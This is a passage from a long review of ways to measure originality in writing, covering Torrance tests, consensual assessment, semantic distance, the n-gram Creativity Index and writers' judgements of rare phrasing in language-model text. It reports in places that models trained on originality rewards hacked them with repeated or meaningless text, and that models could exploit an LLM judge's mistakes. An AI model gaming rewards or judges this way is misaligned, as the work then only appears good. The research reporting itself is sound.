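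There is better evidence that the test shapes teaching in general. Education Today's *NAPLAN Influences Teaching, Learning and Decision Making* describes interviews with 27 teachers and seven school leaders in Queensland. Teachers there chose which kinds of text to teach, and for how long, based on what NAPLAN would test. The Conversation's *Too many adjectives, not enough ideas* says that a decade of formulaic teaching did not improve pupils' results. But flat results could have many causes, and these come from the test whose value is in dispute.

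EducationHQ's *NAPLAN does not kill creativity in writing* defends the test as a national measure of literacy, and dismisses the complaint that Hemingway would have failed it on the grounds that he was writing for a different purpose. This is a fair defence of ACARA, which never claimed that the test would identify great writers, but it is weaker when a teacher uses the test's marking guide to teach creative writing.

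### Amabile's panels

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, a method that uses no criteria. She defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Jeffries writes in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (2012) that Amabile believed nobody could understand creativity without its social context, such as working conditions and outside constraints, whereas most research at the time concentrated on the individual.

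In the standard procedure, every participant does the same open-ended task, such as making a collage or writing a short poem. The researcher then recruits people with experience in that field as judges. They work alone, see the pieces in different random orders, and rate how creative each one is compared with the others. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity and no training, so any agreement must come from what they already know. The judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so the researcher can check that their creativity ratings don't just reflect how well made the pieces are.

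Reported reliabilities usually fall between about 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. These figures are for the panel's average rating and say less about any one judge. If two judges' ratings have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ judges is

$$R_k = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.3$, which is rather weak agreement, reliability is 0.81 for ten judges, 0.56 for three, and only 0.3 for one. A panel can therefore be reliable even though its members often disagree, but its reliability doesn't carry over to a teacher marking alone.

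Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, note that researchers regard the consensual assessment technique as a gold standard, but that its reliability depends on choices about procedure. The choice of judges matters a great deal. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and did not match the experts. The two groups agreed more closely on short stories, with a correlation of 0.71. Mozaffari objects that a panel needs about ten experts, and that the cost tempts people to use cheaper judges, including language models.

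Because the judges compare pieces within a batch, a story that looks daring among dull ones may look ordinary among better ones. A university could not use such ratings to keep grades consistent from year to year. Averaging also hides disagreement. If five judges give a story 7 and five give it 1, it averages 4, the same as a story that all ten judges rated 4, although the divisive story may be more original.

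Seeing the whole batch gives judges some protection against formulaic work, as memory does for any reader. But most studies are a weak test of the technique, because participants have nothing to gain from learning the judges' tastes.

Amabile's 1979 experiment came closer to a real test. Judges generally rated artworks as less creative when the students who made them had expected an evaluation. The exception was a group she had told how to make something judges would find creative, who received higher ratings. Explicit instructions can therefore raise a panel's ratings, at least when only some of the people being judged have received them.

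## Torrance's creativity tests: originality scored by how rare an answer is

Amabile relied on judges to recognise creative work. Psychologists already had a method that needs much less judgement. They give many people the same question, count how often each answer comes up, and score rare answers as original. This criterion is comparative, and its reference set is other people's answers.

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford started this line of research. In 1950, as president of the American Psychological Association, he complained that his colleagues had neglected creativity. He later devised tests of divergent thinking, tasks with many possible answers and no single correct one. One asked people to list uses for a common object such as a newspaper, tyre or shoe. In the 1960s E. Paul Torrance adapted several of Guilford's tasks for the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which became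 the most widely used tests of their kind.

### The tasks and the list of common answers

Kimball (1987) reprints Torrance's manual in *An Analysis of the Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*. The verbal test has seven tasks. In one, people have ten minutes to list unusual uses for cardboard boxes. In others, they suggest ways to make a toy elephant more fun to play with, or work out what would happen if clouds had strings hanging to earth. In the figural test, they turn a given shape, some incomplete figures and pairs of parallel lines into pictures. The publisher, Scholastic Testing Service, still sells a figural version with three picture exercises.

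Scorers count how many relevant answers a person gives, which Torrance called fluency. To score originality, they look up each answer in a list drawn from the tests of 500 people, from kindergarten to college. On most verbal tasks, an answer earns no points if at least 5% of those people gave it, and one point if between 2% and 5% did. Most answers that are not on the list earn two points. One drawing task is scored from zero to five, and an answer must appear in fewer than 1% of the tests to earn five.

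The manual includes a scored test by a sixth-grade girl who thought of 11 uses for cardboard boxes. She got no points for holding groceries, one for holding plants and two for making totem poles. Her 11 answers earned five points altogether.

An unlisted answer earns two points only if it shows "creative strength", meaning it took some mental effort to get away from the obvious. Torrance also told scorers to ignore impossible uses, such as making a live dog, but otherwise to follow the list. When teachers with no training scored verbal tests from the manual alone, their originality scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of trained scorers. For a secretary, the figure was only 0.76. Torrance thought agreement fell when a scorer "substitutes his own concept of what is original". A university that asks for "highly original" stories relies on the marker's own concept, which Torrance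 treated as a source of error.

### An example with 200 people

Suppose 200 people list uses for a brick, and we build the list of common answers from their replies. The table compares Torrance's cut-offs with a simpler rule that the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan introduced in 1965. Under their rule, an answer scores one point if nobody else in the sample gave it and zero otherwise.

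| Use for a brick | People | Share | Torrance's cut-offs | Wallach and Kogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 150 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Prop a door open | 44 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Grind it up for red paint | 6 | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| Heat it to warm a bed | 1 | 0.5% | 2 | 1 |
| "Brick the Tuesday" | 1 | 0.5% | 2, unless the scorer rejects it | 1 |

A pure count gives the bed-warmer and the nonsense the same credit, because it doesn't measure appropriateness. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) quotes such an answer from a real sample, "You know, that thing that hangs on a tree trunk". It was unique, and the scorer had to decide whether it deserved a point. Scorers also have to decide whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same answer, in which case neither is unique.

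### Sample size and the number of answers

Wallach and Kogan's rule also makes a person's score depend on how many others took the test. If each person has a probability $q$ of giving a certain answer, and they answer independently, then the chance that somebody who gives it is the only one among $N$ people is

$$(1-q)^{N-1}$$

If someone gives an answer that 1% of people give, the chance that no one else in the sample gives it is 83% in a sample of 20 and 14% in a sample of 200. The answer is equally unusual in either case, but in the larger sample it will probably get no originality points. Silvia and colleagues point out that a huge sample might contain no unique answers at all, so everyone in it would appear to lack originality.

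A fixed percentage is better, as *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* recommends, because the cut-off then doesn't tighten as people join the sample. With Torrance's published list, the size of the new group doesn't matter at all. But whoever compiles such a list still needs a large sample. With only 100 or 200 people, frequency-based scores are too imprecise, and the scores for answers that appear once are the least reliable. One appearance in 200 tests could mean that one person in 100 would give the answer, or one in 10,000.

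Torrance's list doesn't solve the other statistical problem, which is that people who write more get higher scores. Suppose a fifth of each person's answers earn a point. Someone who gives five answers will score about 1 and someone who gives 20 about 4, although their answers are equally unusual. *Rejoinder* (Silvia, Winterstein and Willse, 2008), a reply to critics, reports a median correlation of 0.88 between fluency (the number of answers) and originality in the Torrance norms. Torrance and others had defended the overlap by arguing that creative people do produce a lot of ideas. Silvia and colleagues called this an "admission of psychometric defeat", since two scores that agree so closely are practically interchangeable. Dividing the points by the number of answers would remove the advantage, but a person who wrote down one rare idea and stopped would get a perfect score.

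### The list gets old

Kimball wanted to know whether answers that were rare when Torrance compiled his lists had since become common. In 1986 and 1987 she gave the tests to 120 interior design students in Oklahoma, made a new list from their answers and used it to rescore five of the tasks. The old and new scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.94, and she concluded that the old guide was still valid.

Kimball's method can't support that conclusion, because she measured how common an answer was by its share of all answers, whereas Torrance used the share of people who gave it. In one task, students guessed what might happen to a figure looking into some water, and "take a bath" came up 16 times. That was about 1% of the 1,300 answers, so Kimball gave it two points. But if 16 different students wrote it, it came from 13% of them and would have scored zero under Torrance's rule. Nearly every answer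 got two points under Kimball's rule, so the new score was little more than another count of how much each student had written.

The list's age became important in a public argument about whether American children were losing their creativity. In *The Creativity Crisis*, Kim (2011) analysed the figural scores of 272,599 people. After the first edition of 1966, the publisher had revised the norms in 1974, 1984, 1990, 1998 and 2008. New norms change how a person's total compares with other people's, but not which answers earn points. Scorers in 2008 were still using the 1984 list of common answers to decide that.

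Kim gives the example of someone who, in 2011, turned the parallel lines in one task into an iPod. The drawing would get credit for originality because nobody drew iPods in 1984, so they are not on the list. Torrance had suggested updating the lists over time and adapting them to different cultures. An old list should push scores up, yet average originality fell from 14.69 in 1990 to 14.14 in 1998 and was 14.25 in 2008. Kim concluded that the true decline, at least among younger children, was probably larger than the measured one.

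The recorded decline was tiny. From kindergarten to third grade, where it was largest, originality fell by 0.07 of a standard deviation between 1990 and 2008, while seventh and eighth graders improved by 0.15. People also gave fewer answers in 2008, and average originality divided by average fluency rose slightly, from 0.68 points per answer to 0.71. That could mean that the drawings had become a little more unusual or that the list had become a little more out of date, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The publisher also gave no details of how it chose the people in each sample, so part of any change may come from who took the test.

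Baptiste Barbot and Sameh Said-Metwaly published a critique of Kim's work in 2021. *What Happens When a Korean Woman Scholar Names the Creativity Crisis*, a preprint defending her, rejects several of their charges as false, including the charge that she left out effect sizes and analyses by age. Her article does contain both, but that does not settle whether creativity fell, because nobody knows how much the old list inflated the scores. A fresh list for each edition would not have settled it either, because if "original" means rare among one's contemporaries, a whole generation could become more inventive without its average score rising much.

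### Telling people to be original

In his instructions, Torrance asked people for ideas that "no one else will think of", which is in effect a comparative criterion. He didn't describe what such ideas are like, and he told examiners not to give examples of good answers, because examples tend to make people less original.

Telling people to be creative changes their answers. In a 2014 experiment, Emily Nusbaum, Paul Silvia and Roger Beaty asked students for either as many uses of an object as possible or creative uses. Students asked for creative uses gave fewer answers, but raters judged those answers more creative, so they were not merely odd. Other experiments have found that such instructions also affect essays, stories and collages. Because these instructions tend to reduce the number of answers, a score that adds up points for rarity can understate the improvement.

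Part of the reason may be that obvious ideas come first. According to research that Silvia and colleagues cite, people's later answers are usually more creative than their first few, and answers they make up on the spot are more creative than ones they remember. Somebody who knows that originality counts can reject the wall and the doorstop and keep thinking. David Harrington found in 1975 that the instruction also increased the differences between people and made their scores a better measure of creativity, which is the opposite of saturation. But his participants had no list of rewarded answers to learn. Anyone who knew that totem poles earned two points could write "totem poles" every time, and would keep getting the points if the list never changed.

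### Ratings instead of counts

Guilford had also used people's ratings of how clever or remote an answer was, and many researchers have returned to ratings. Silvia and colleagues proposed a version in *Assessing creativity with divergent thinking tasks* (2008). Each person picks their two best answers, and only these count towards the score, so writing more answers doesn't automatically raise it. In *Assessment of Divergent Thinking by means of the Subjective Top-Scoring Method* (2013), Benedek, Mühlmann and colleagues studied how many best answers to count and how long to give people.

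The method takes a lot of work. In the 2009 study, 226 students listed uses for a brick and a knife, and three research assistants rated all 3,224 or so answers from 1 to 5. Three other raters gave each sheet of answers a single mark, a shortcut that cut the number of ratings from 9,672 to 1,356. The shortcut scores were reasonably reliable, at 0.83, but less informative. Personality traits, chiefly openness to experience and low conscientiousness, accounted for only 16% of their variation, compared with 48% for the two-best scores.

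Other researchers have tried to do without raters by measuring semantic distance, or how far apart two meanings are. A computer program represents each word as a long list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in a large body of text. If $u$ stands for "brick" and $v$ for the answer, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

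"Wall" should be close to "brick", and "bed-warmer" should be further away. The score doesn't depend on who else took the test, and a researcher can apply it to thousands of answers with almost no effort. In *Applying Automated Originality Scoring to the Verbal Form of Torrance Tests*, Acar, Berthiaume and colleagues tried three text-mining methods on the answers of 225 people and concluded that such systems could score both the unusual-uses task and the one about clouds with strings.

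However, semantic distance compares an answer with the question, not with other answers. If a hundred people suggest warming a bed, they all get the same high score. Nonsense answers such as "Tuesday" can also score well because they have little to do with bricks. Semantic distance also agrees poorly with human raters. Peter Organisciak and colleagues reported in *Beyond Semantic Distance* (2023) that existing systems had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.26 with people's ratings of individual answers. Their own system, Ocsai, a language model trained on about 27,000 answers that people had already rated, reached 0.81.

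Ocsai can give a nonsensical answer a low mark if its human raters did, which neither a count nor a distance can do. But because it was trained on past ratings, it may keep giving high scores to ideas that readers have tired of, much as the 1984 list does to iPods. When researchers compared Ocsai, a similar system called CLAUS and GPT-4o with human raters, the automatic systems tended to favour answers written by AI. This tendency disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much detail each answer contained, which suggests that a test taker could get a higher score from these systems by describing an ordinary use for a brick in more detail.

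## The Creativity Index: distance from text already on the web

Torrance could list common answers because his tasks were short. Nobody could compile such a list for short stories, since two people almost never write the same one. Computer scientists instead cut a text into short sequences of words and look each one up in a reference set, either a language model's training data or a large sample of the web. A text counts as more original when more of its sequences are missing from that set.

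### Counting unseen sequences

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the reference set. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, illustrate the count with letters instead of words. Suppose the reference set is "hello" and "world", and the new text is "lloyd". Only one of its five letters is new, the "y". Two of its four pairs are new, as are two of its three triples and both of its four-letter runs. Novelty rises with $n$, so a novelty figure means little unless we know its $n$.

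"Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG" measures the novelty of text from Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. That data contains about 334 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To search it, the paper introduces Rusty-DAWG, an index whose lookup time depends on the length of the new text and not on the size of the training data. The paper compares Pythia's text with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after Pythia's data was collected. Text held back from the same collection was unsuitable for this comparison because a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

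The largest Pythia model's text had a higher share of new two-token sequences than the human text (8% against 5%), but a lower share of new ten-token sequences (93% against 98%). Many of the long passages it repeated were software licences and standard lines of code, which human programmers copy too. Larger models generally produced less novel text than smaller ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks improbable words, also reduced novelty. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new.

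### Rebuilding a text from snippets

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of what seems creative in language models' writing comes from the people whose work the models were trained on. Their Creativity Index measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets found on the web.

A word counts as new at length $n$ if it isn't part of any run of $n$ or more words that occurs in the reference set. The quantity $\text{uniq}(x,n)$ is the share of words in text $x$ that are new in this sense, and the index adds up these shares from some minimum length $L$ upwards:

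$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{n \geq L} \text{uniq}(x,n)$$

Lu and colleagues use values of $n$ from 5 to 12. Almost every word belongs to some matching run at the low end of this range, and almost none does at the high end. The sum has eight terms of at most 1 each, so *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, divides it by 8 to get a score between 0 and 1.

The invented sentence "At the end of the day the moon ironed her gloves and went back to bed" has 16 words. Suppose the web contains the first seven words as a run and the last five as another, but no other run of five or more words from the sentence.

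| Minimum length $n$ | Words in a matching run | New words | $\text{uniq}(x,n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 0.5625 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 0.5625 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 | 16 | 1 each time |

The sum is 6.375, and dividing it by 8 gives 0.80. At length 5, the only new words are "moon ironed her gloves", which are also the words a reader would notice. But if we replace them with "plumber invoiced her cousin", the score stays the same, provided the matching runs don't get longer.

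The 16 words contain 78 different runs of five or more, and a passage of 256 words contains 31,878. Looking up each one would take too long, so Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm called DJ Search. It keeps one pointer at the start of the current run and another at the end. If the run occurs on the web, the end pointer moves one word to the right to try a longer run. If the run doesn't occur, longer runs from the same start can't occur either, so the start pointer moves one word to the right. The search never has to go back, because when words 1 to 7 match, words 2 to 7 must too. In the example, it finds words 1 to 5, 1 to 6 and 1 to 7, doesn't find 1 to 8, and then tries 2 to 8. It needs 15 lookups for the whole sentence. Every lookup moves at least one pointer forward, so the 256-word passage needs at most about 512.

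DJ Search can also find near matches, such as paraphrases. For each meaningful word in one run, it finds the word in the other run that is closest in meaning, using lists of numbers like those used to measure semantic distance. It averages the distances, repeats the comparison in the opposite direction and keeps the larger average. If that average is below a threshold, the two runs count as a match. This method is slower, so the algorithm uses it only when it finds no exact match, and only on the documents most similar to the text.

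### Authors, chatbots and alignment training

Lu and colleagues used a web collection called RedPajama as their reference set. It contains about 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study with the same settings. Lu and colleagues took 100 passages each from novels, modern poems and famous speeches, and asked five models to write in the same genres from an opening line. The models included GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and the ChatGPT of the time. These are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

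Based on exact matches alone, the human authors' index was 52% higher than the models' for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches, an average of 66%. Including near matches widened the gap for novels to 103%, which suggests that the models were paraphrasing as well as repeating. Prompts such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's index, although similar instructions do change what people write in creativity tests.

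Classic novels scored 22% higher on the Creativity Index than popular fiction for young adults. Lu and colleagues think the classics' complex themes and rich language may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the web consists mostly of modern English, so Dickens would look unusual there even in his weaker passages.

The researchers also compared three models before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. The index fell by 30% when they counted only exact matches, but by only 9% when they also counted near matches. They suggest the models had converged on a style of phrasing that human raters liked.

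Later studies did not find the same fall. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the open model OLMo on single lines of poetry, and the share of unseen five-word sequences rose from 41% before alignment training to 71% after it. They suggest that the results differ because they searched OLMo's own training data, whereas Lu and colleagues searched the web at large. That can't be the full explanation, because Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) also used a general collection of text in *ParaPO*, a study of how to reduce copying, and still found higher uniqueness in an aligned model. Stories by the basic version of Llama 3.1 had an average uniqueness of 0.38, compared with 0.49 for a fully aligned version.

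The score also depends heavily on the settings. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Lu) compared film plots written by people and by language models. With one reference set and runs of exactly five words, the human plots scored 0.48 and the models' 0.26. Averaging over lengths 5 to 11 gave scores of 0.87 and 0.78, less than half the original gap. With another reference set, the same human plots scored 0.65 at length 5. A rubric that required a score of at least 0.6 would pass or fail them depending on a technical choice unrelated to the stories.

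### Adding a judgement of quality

The index doesn't measure appropriateness. If we shuffle the 16 words about the moon at random, almost none of the resulting five-word sequences will appear on the web, and the score will rise from 0.80 to about 1.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to fix this by combining originality with quality. Their measure of originality, $o$, is the share of n-grams missing from the model's training data, with $n$ set to 4, 5 or 6. For quality, $q$, the language model GPT-4o gives a mark from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. They then take the harmonic mean:

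$$H = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

Suppose a piece of near-gibberish scores 0.9 for originality and 0.2 for quality. Its plain average would be 0.55, the same as for a piece that scores 0.55 on both. Its harmonic mean is $0.36 / 1.1$, or about 0.33, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. If either score is zero, the harmonic mean is zero, so an incoherent story such as Story C would score zero.

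As the temperature of the basic OLMo model was raised from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen n-grams kept climbing, while quality eventually collapsed. The harmonic mean of the two rose and then fell, so a developer who used it to choose a temperature would have picked a sensible one rather than the highest setting, which had the most unseen n-grams. Asking an aligned model for rare and high-quality work raised the harmonic mean slightly on stories and poems but lowered it on practical problems, such as how to do a job with the wrong household tools.

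The formula treats originality and quality as interchangeable, so a polished but mostly copied piece, with 0.2 for originality and 0.9 for quality, also gets 0.33. The score depends on the judge too, and GPT-4o's marks correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62, which is moderate agreement at best. Although the n-gram count is exact, a model in training could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

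### The index as a criterion

A teacher or developer could write this criterion years before seeing the work: "At least 70% of the words must fall outside any five-word sequence that already appears on the web." Like other comparative criteria, it doesn't give writers a formula to copy. A program can also apply it the same way every time, whereas no marker can apply "highly original" that consistently.

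People can still write to score well on the Creativity Index. Somebody who copies a page and replaces every fifth word with a synonym will break up nearly all the exact matches of five words or more. Counting near matches as well is meant to catch this, but it compares short stretches of wording, not plots, so a pupil who sets Cinderella in a shipping office would score well with or without it.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* includes a more direct test of whether the index detects new ideas. Unconventional solutions to practical problems scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. Papers accepted by an AI conference scored 0.71, as did rejected papers of similar soundness and presentation. Acceptance is an imperfect sign of originality, but an index that measured the novelty of ideas should have detected at least one of these differences. The index is also a loose guide to creative wording.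 *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that about 91% of the phrases with the highest n-gram novelty were not considered creative by expert writers.

A text that is already in the reference set scores zero, however original it was when it appeared. Lu, Sclar and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied or quoted the text they were scoring, or that mentioned its author or title. In doubtful cases they had a language model decide, guided by worked examples. In one example, a passage about "an old man who fished alone in a lobster boat" plainly imitates Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but the correct answer given is that it is neither a copy nor a quotation. If such a passage stays in the reference set, the phrases it borrowed count against Hemingway. Kant wanted original work to serve other artists as a model, but under this index, each such imitation that doesn't name the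 work or its author lowers the author's score.

A rubric can avoid most of this trouble by scoring a story once, before publication. But if the reference set is frozen, the phrase "the moon ironed her gloves" could earn full credit in every rollout. Updating the set to prevent this would mean constantly rebuilding the index.

Another obstacle is that checking whether a model is copying requires searching its training data, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish. A sentence copied from a private source looks new if the search covers only the public web, so Lu and colleagues concede that these models may get inflated scores. For GPT-4, they instead searched continuations of 150,000 sentences written by three open models, on the theory that models trained on similar data repeat similar phrases. Human authors scored 30% higher than GPT-4. But this shows only that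 GPT-4's writing was more like the other models' output than human writing was, and GPT-4 could have copied from private books without lowering its score. The developer of a commercial model could search its own data, but outsiders would have to trust the result.

### Training models to move away from existing text

Nobody appears to have published a training run that uses the Creativity Index itself as the reward. The closest case is *ParaPO*, which trained models on pairs of passages. Chen, Brahman and colleagues gave a model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully from memory. They had a second model paraphrase these passages, then trained the first to produce each paraphrase rather than its original.

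In stories by the aligned version of Llama 3.1, the share of 11-word sequences found in the reference set fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, and average uniqueness rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The share of five-word sequences found there fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%, and in poems it rose from 92.4% to 95.4%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to depart from a memorised passage only after reproducing a long stretch of it. That is enough to improve the index without making the story any fresher. They also acknowledge that the method does not address copied events or characters.

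The training also reduced the model's success at reciting famous books and poems on request, an ability users want, from 28% to 5.5%. A variant that learned to follow instructions about whether to copy kept this ability, at 27.5%, when the instruction allowed copying.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, did use a measure of originality as a reward, though it doesn't search a collection of text. If $z$ is the request, $x$ the answer and $p$ the probability according to a frozen copy of the model, the reward is roughly

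$$r = \log p(z \mid x) - \log p(x \mid z)$$

The first term rewards an answer from which one could guess the request, so a sonnet about rain should still be recognisable as one. The second rewards an answer that the original model would have been unlikely to give.

They trained a Llama model to write poems this way and compared the results with about 84,000 public-domain poems. The longest run of tokens any of its poems shared with an existing one fell from 149 to 8, but its score for keeping to the number of lines a form requires dropped from 0.36 to 0.08. On a separate benchmark, the number of distinct answers among another Llama model's ten answers to a prompt rose from about four to nearly nine, with no loss of quality.

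When this reward was the only target, the researchers also saw some reward hacking. A model can raise the first term by repeating the request, or the second by writing something unpredictable and meaningless. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented most of these failures. It also brought the score for line counts in the poems back up to 0.30, while the longest copied run grew only to 16 tokens.

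## The close-reading experiment: what writers think of phrases that score as new

A search can show that a phrase is new, but not whether anyone would admire it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Arkadiy Saakyan, Najoung Kim, Smaranda Muresan and Tuhin Chakrabarty tested how often rare phrases are also good. They recruited 26 professional writers, partly through the mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes, and paid them to read short passages of fiction phrase by phrase.

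### Three questions about each phrase

Half of the 100 passages came from stories in *The New Yorker* and were about 400 words long. Two language models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half. The researchers chose these models because their training data are public, which makes it possible to measure how rare a phrase is in the text a model learned from. To produce each passage, a model received a one-sentence summary of a *New Yorker* extract and wrote a scene of similar length in the style of its author.

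The researchers split every passage into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them, favouring those with unseen word sequences. Three writers then judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fit the passage, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if the writer answered yes to all three questions. Writers who called an expression novel had to explain why. They also marked 241 creative expressions that the researchers hadn't highlighted.

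The writers gave 8,618 sets of answers, including those from a small follow-up with newer models. They called an expression novel only about 7% of the time. The study reports an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, where 1 would be perfect, meaning that two writers gave the same answer about 89% of the time. But two people who each ticked 7% of the expressions at random would agree about 87% of the time, because both would leave most of them unticked. The writers mostly agreed about which phrases were ordinary, and agreed much less about which ones were novel.

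### How well rarity predicts creativity

Saakyan and colleagues measured rarity by perplexity, which is high when the words of an expression seldom follow one another in the training data. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for some writers being more generous than others and some passages offering more to admire. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation increase in rarity. The table shows their results as probabilities for a human-written expression judged by a writer of average generosity.

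| Rarity of the wording | Chance that the writer calls it creative |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 1.9% |
| Average | 3.6% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 6.8% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 12.5% |

Rarity is therefore evidence of creativity, but even when the wording is very rare, about seven expressions in eight don't strike the reader as creative. Among the rarest quarter of expressions, 91% of the verdicts were negative, and 79% of the expressions impressed none of the writers who read them.

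The 91% figure makes the measure look worse than it is. The writers called only about 7% of expressions novel, so even a measure that put all of those in its top quarter would have filled at most 28% of it. Most of the rare expressions weren't bad, either. A clause about a particular dentist on a particular street is almost certain to be new, and readers pass over it without noticing. But a rubric criterion that rewards rare wording would still mostly reward phrases like these.

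The measure also misses good phrases. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer judged creative had wording that was less rare than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for conveying the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. Another was "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen". The words are ordinary, but the writer who chose it explained that the passage had until then been an innocuous description of a date. The sentence's placement surprised the reader, and no comparison of its wording with other texts could detect that.

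Writers also rejected some rare expressions. One complained that OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" mixed its metaphors. In the follow-up, GPT-5 described someone saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which the study lists among the expressions that didn't fit their passage. The instructions to the writers had offered a similar image, tables that seem to have grown heavier since a woman walked in, as an example of what could count as surprising. A descriptive criterion that gave credit for attributing feelings to furniture would have to pass both images.

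### When rare wording stops fitting

In the *New Yorker* passages, rare expressions fitted their context as well as common ones did. In the models' passages they fitted less well, even after the researchers excluded expressions that made no sense. For OLMo-2, each standard deviation of rarity lowered an expression's odds of fitting by about 38%. The estimated chance of a misfit was still small, rising from 1.3% at average rarity to 3.2% at two standard deviations above it. For the older OLMo, it rose from about 8% to 11% over the same range.

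*Death of the Novel(ty)* interprets this as a warning about models that try to produce newer text. The experiment can't quite show that, because nobody had asked the models to be novel or rewarded them for it. A botched phrase is likely to be rare simply because it is botched. A magazine's editors had also worked on the human passages and would have removed most such phrases. In Padmakumar and colleagues' temperature test, the share of unseen word sequences kept rising after quality had collapsed, which is more direct evidence of what happens when someone pushes a model towards rare phrasing.

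OLMo and OLMo-2 are also weaker than commercial models, so Saakyan and colleagues ran a follow-up in which GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages and four of the writers judged them. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for either model as for the human authors. This estimate is rough because there were so few passages, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The writers found 43 misfits in GPT-5's passages and 12 in Claude's. Rarer wording again tended to fit less well in both models' passages, though chance could explain the pattern. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

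### Rare wording in newer models

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) study later models in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They treat rare wording as a cause of difficulty for readers and do not ask whether it is creative. They collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, and five were small open models. The larger models discussed everyday topics with a simulated user and fixed bugs in five real programs, explaining their changes as they went. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, 980 in total.

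Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. These included pairs of words that never occur together in a reference collection, nouns used as verbs (as in "calendar it"), and inanimate subjects doing things that normally only living things do. For example, one model wrote that a conversation was "eating its own tail".

To test whether the models could have written more simply, the researchers used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording. For example, "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes less common after this process, a plainer wording was available and the model didn't use it. Unseen word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects all became less common for almost all of the nine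 larger models.

Translation makes most text plainer, whoever wrote it, so this result alone doesn't prove that models overuse these features. But translation changed little in the text of the small Llama models or the basic version of Olmo 3, a successor to the models in the close-reading study. It changed more in the text of the Olmo version trained to follow instructions, and more still in that of the version trained to reason, which resembled the frontier models. Something in later training seems to cause the difference.

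The researchers also compared the models' essays with 2,934 well-marked essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used more unseen word pairs than the pupils, and more often paired a lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one, though teenagers may write more plainly than novelists. Lu and colleagues found that human authors' wording is rarer than models', which seems to conflict with this result, but they looked at runs of five words or more. Merrill and colleagues had found that a model can produce more new pairs than people do while repeating more long passages. A rubric that measured pairs could therefore rank people and models in the opposite order from one that measured longer runs.

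Why would a model trained on human writing drift away from it? Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming is responsible, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone finds them easy to read, while limits on length favour dense phrasing. They tested part of this idea on a small model that had to turn descriptions of events into sentences. The reward was essentially

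$$r = c - \lambda n$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for an incorrect one, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token. With $\lambda = 0.01$, "the book the professor wrote" earns 0.01 more than "the book that the professor wrote". This tiny difference was enough. Unless a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, it dropped an optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit the word depending on the context. It also began dropping "that" from kinds of sentence it had not met in training.

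The experiment shows that a reward can change a model's grammar without mentioning grammar, though not that the same pressure produces rare word pairs or nouns used as verbs. If the pressure does produce them, a judge who gives credit for rare wording may be rewarding the model for using fewer tokens.

### New phrases from a familiar pattern

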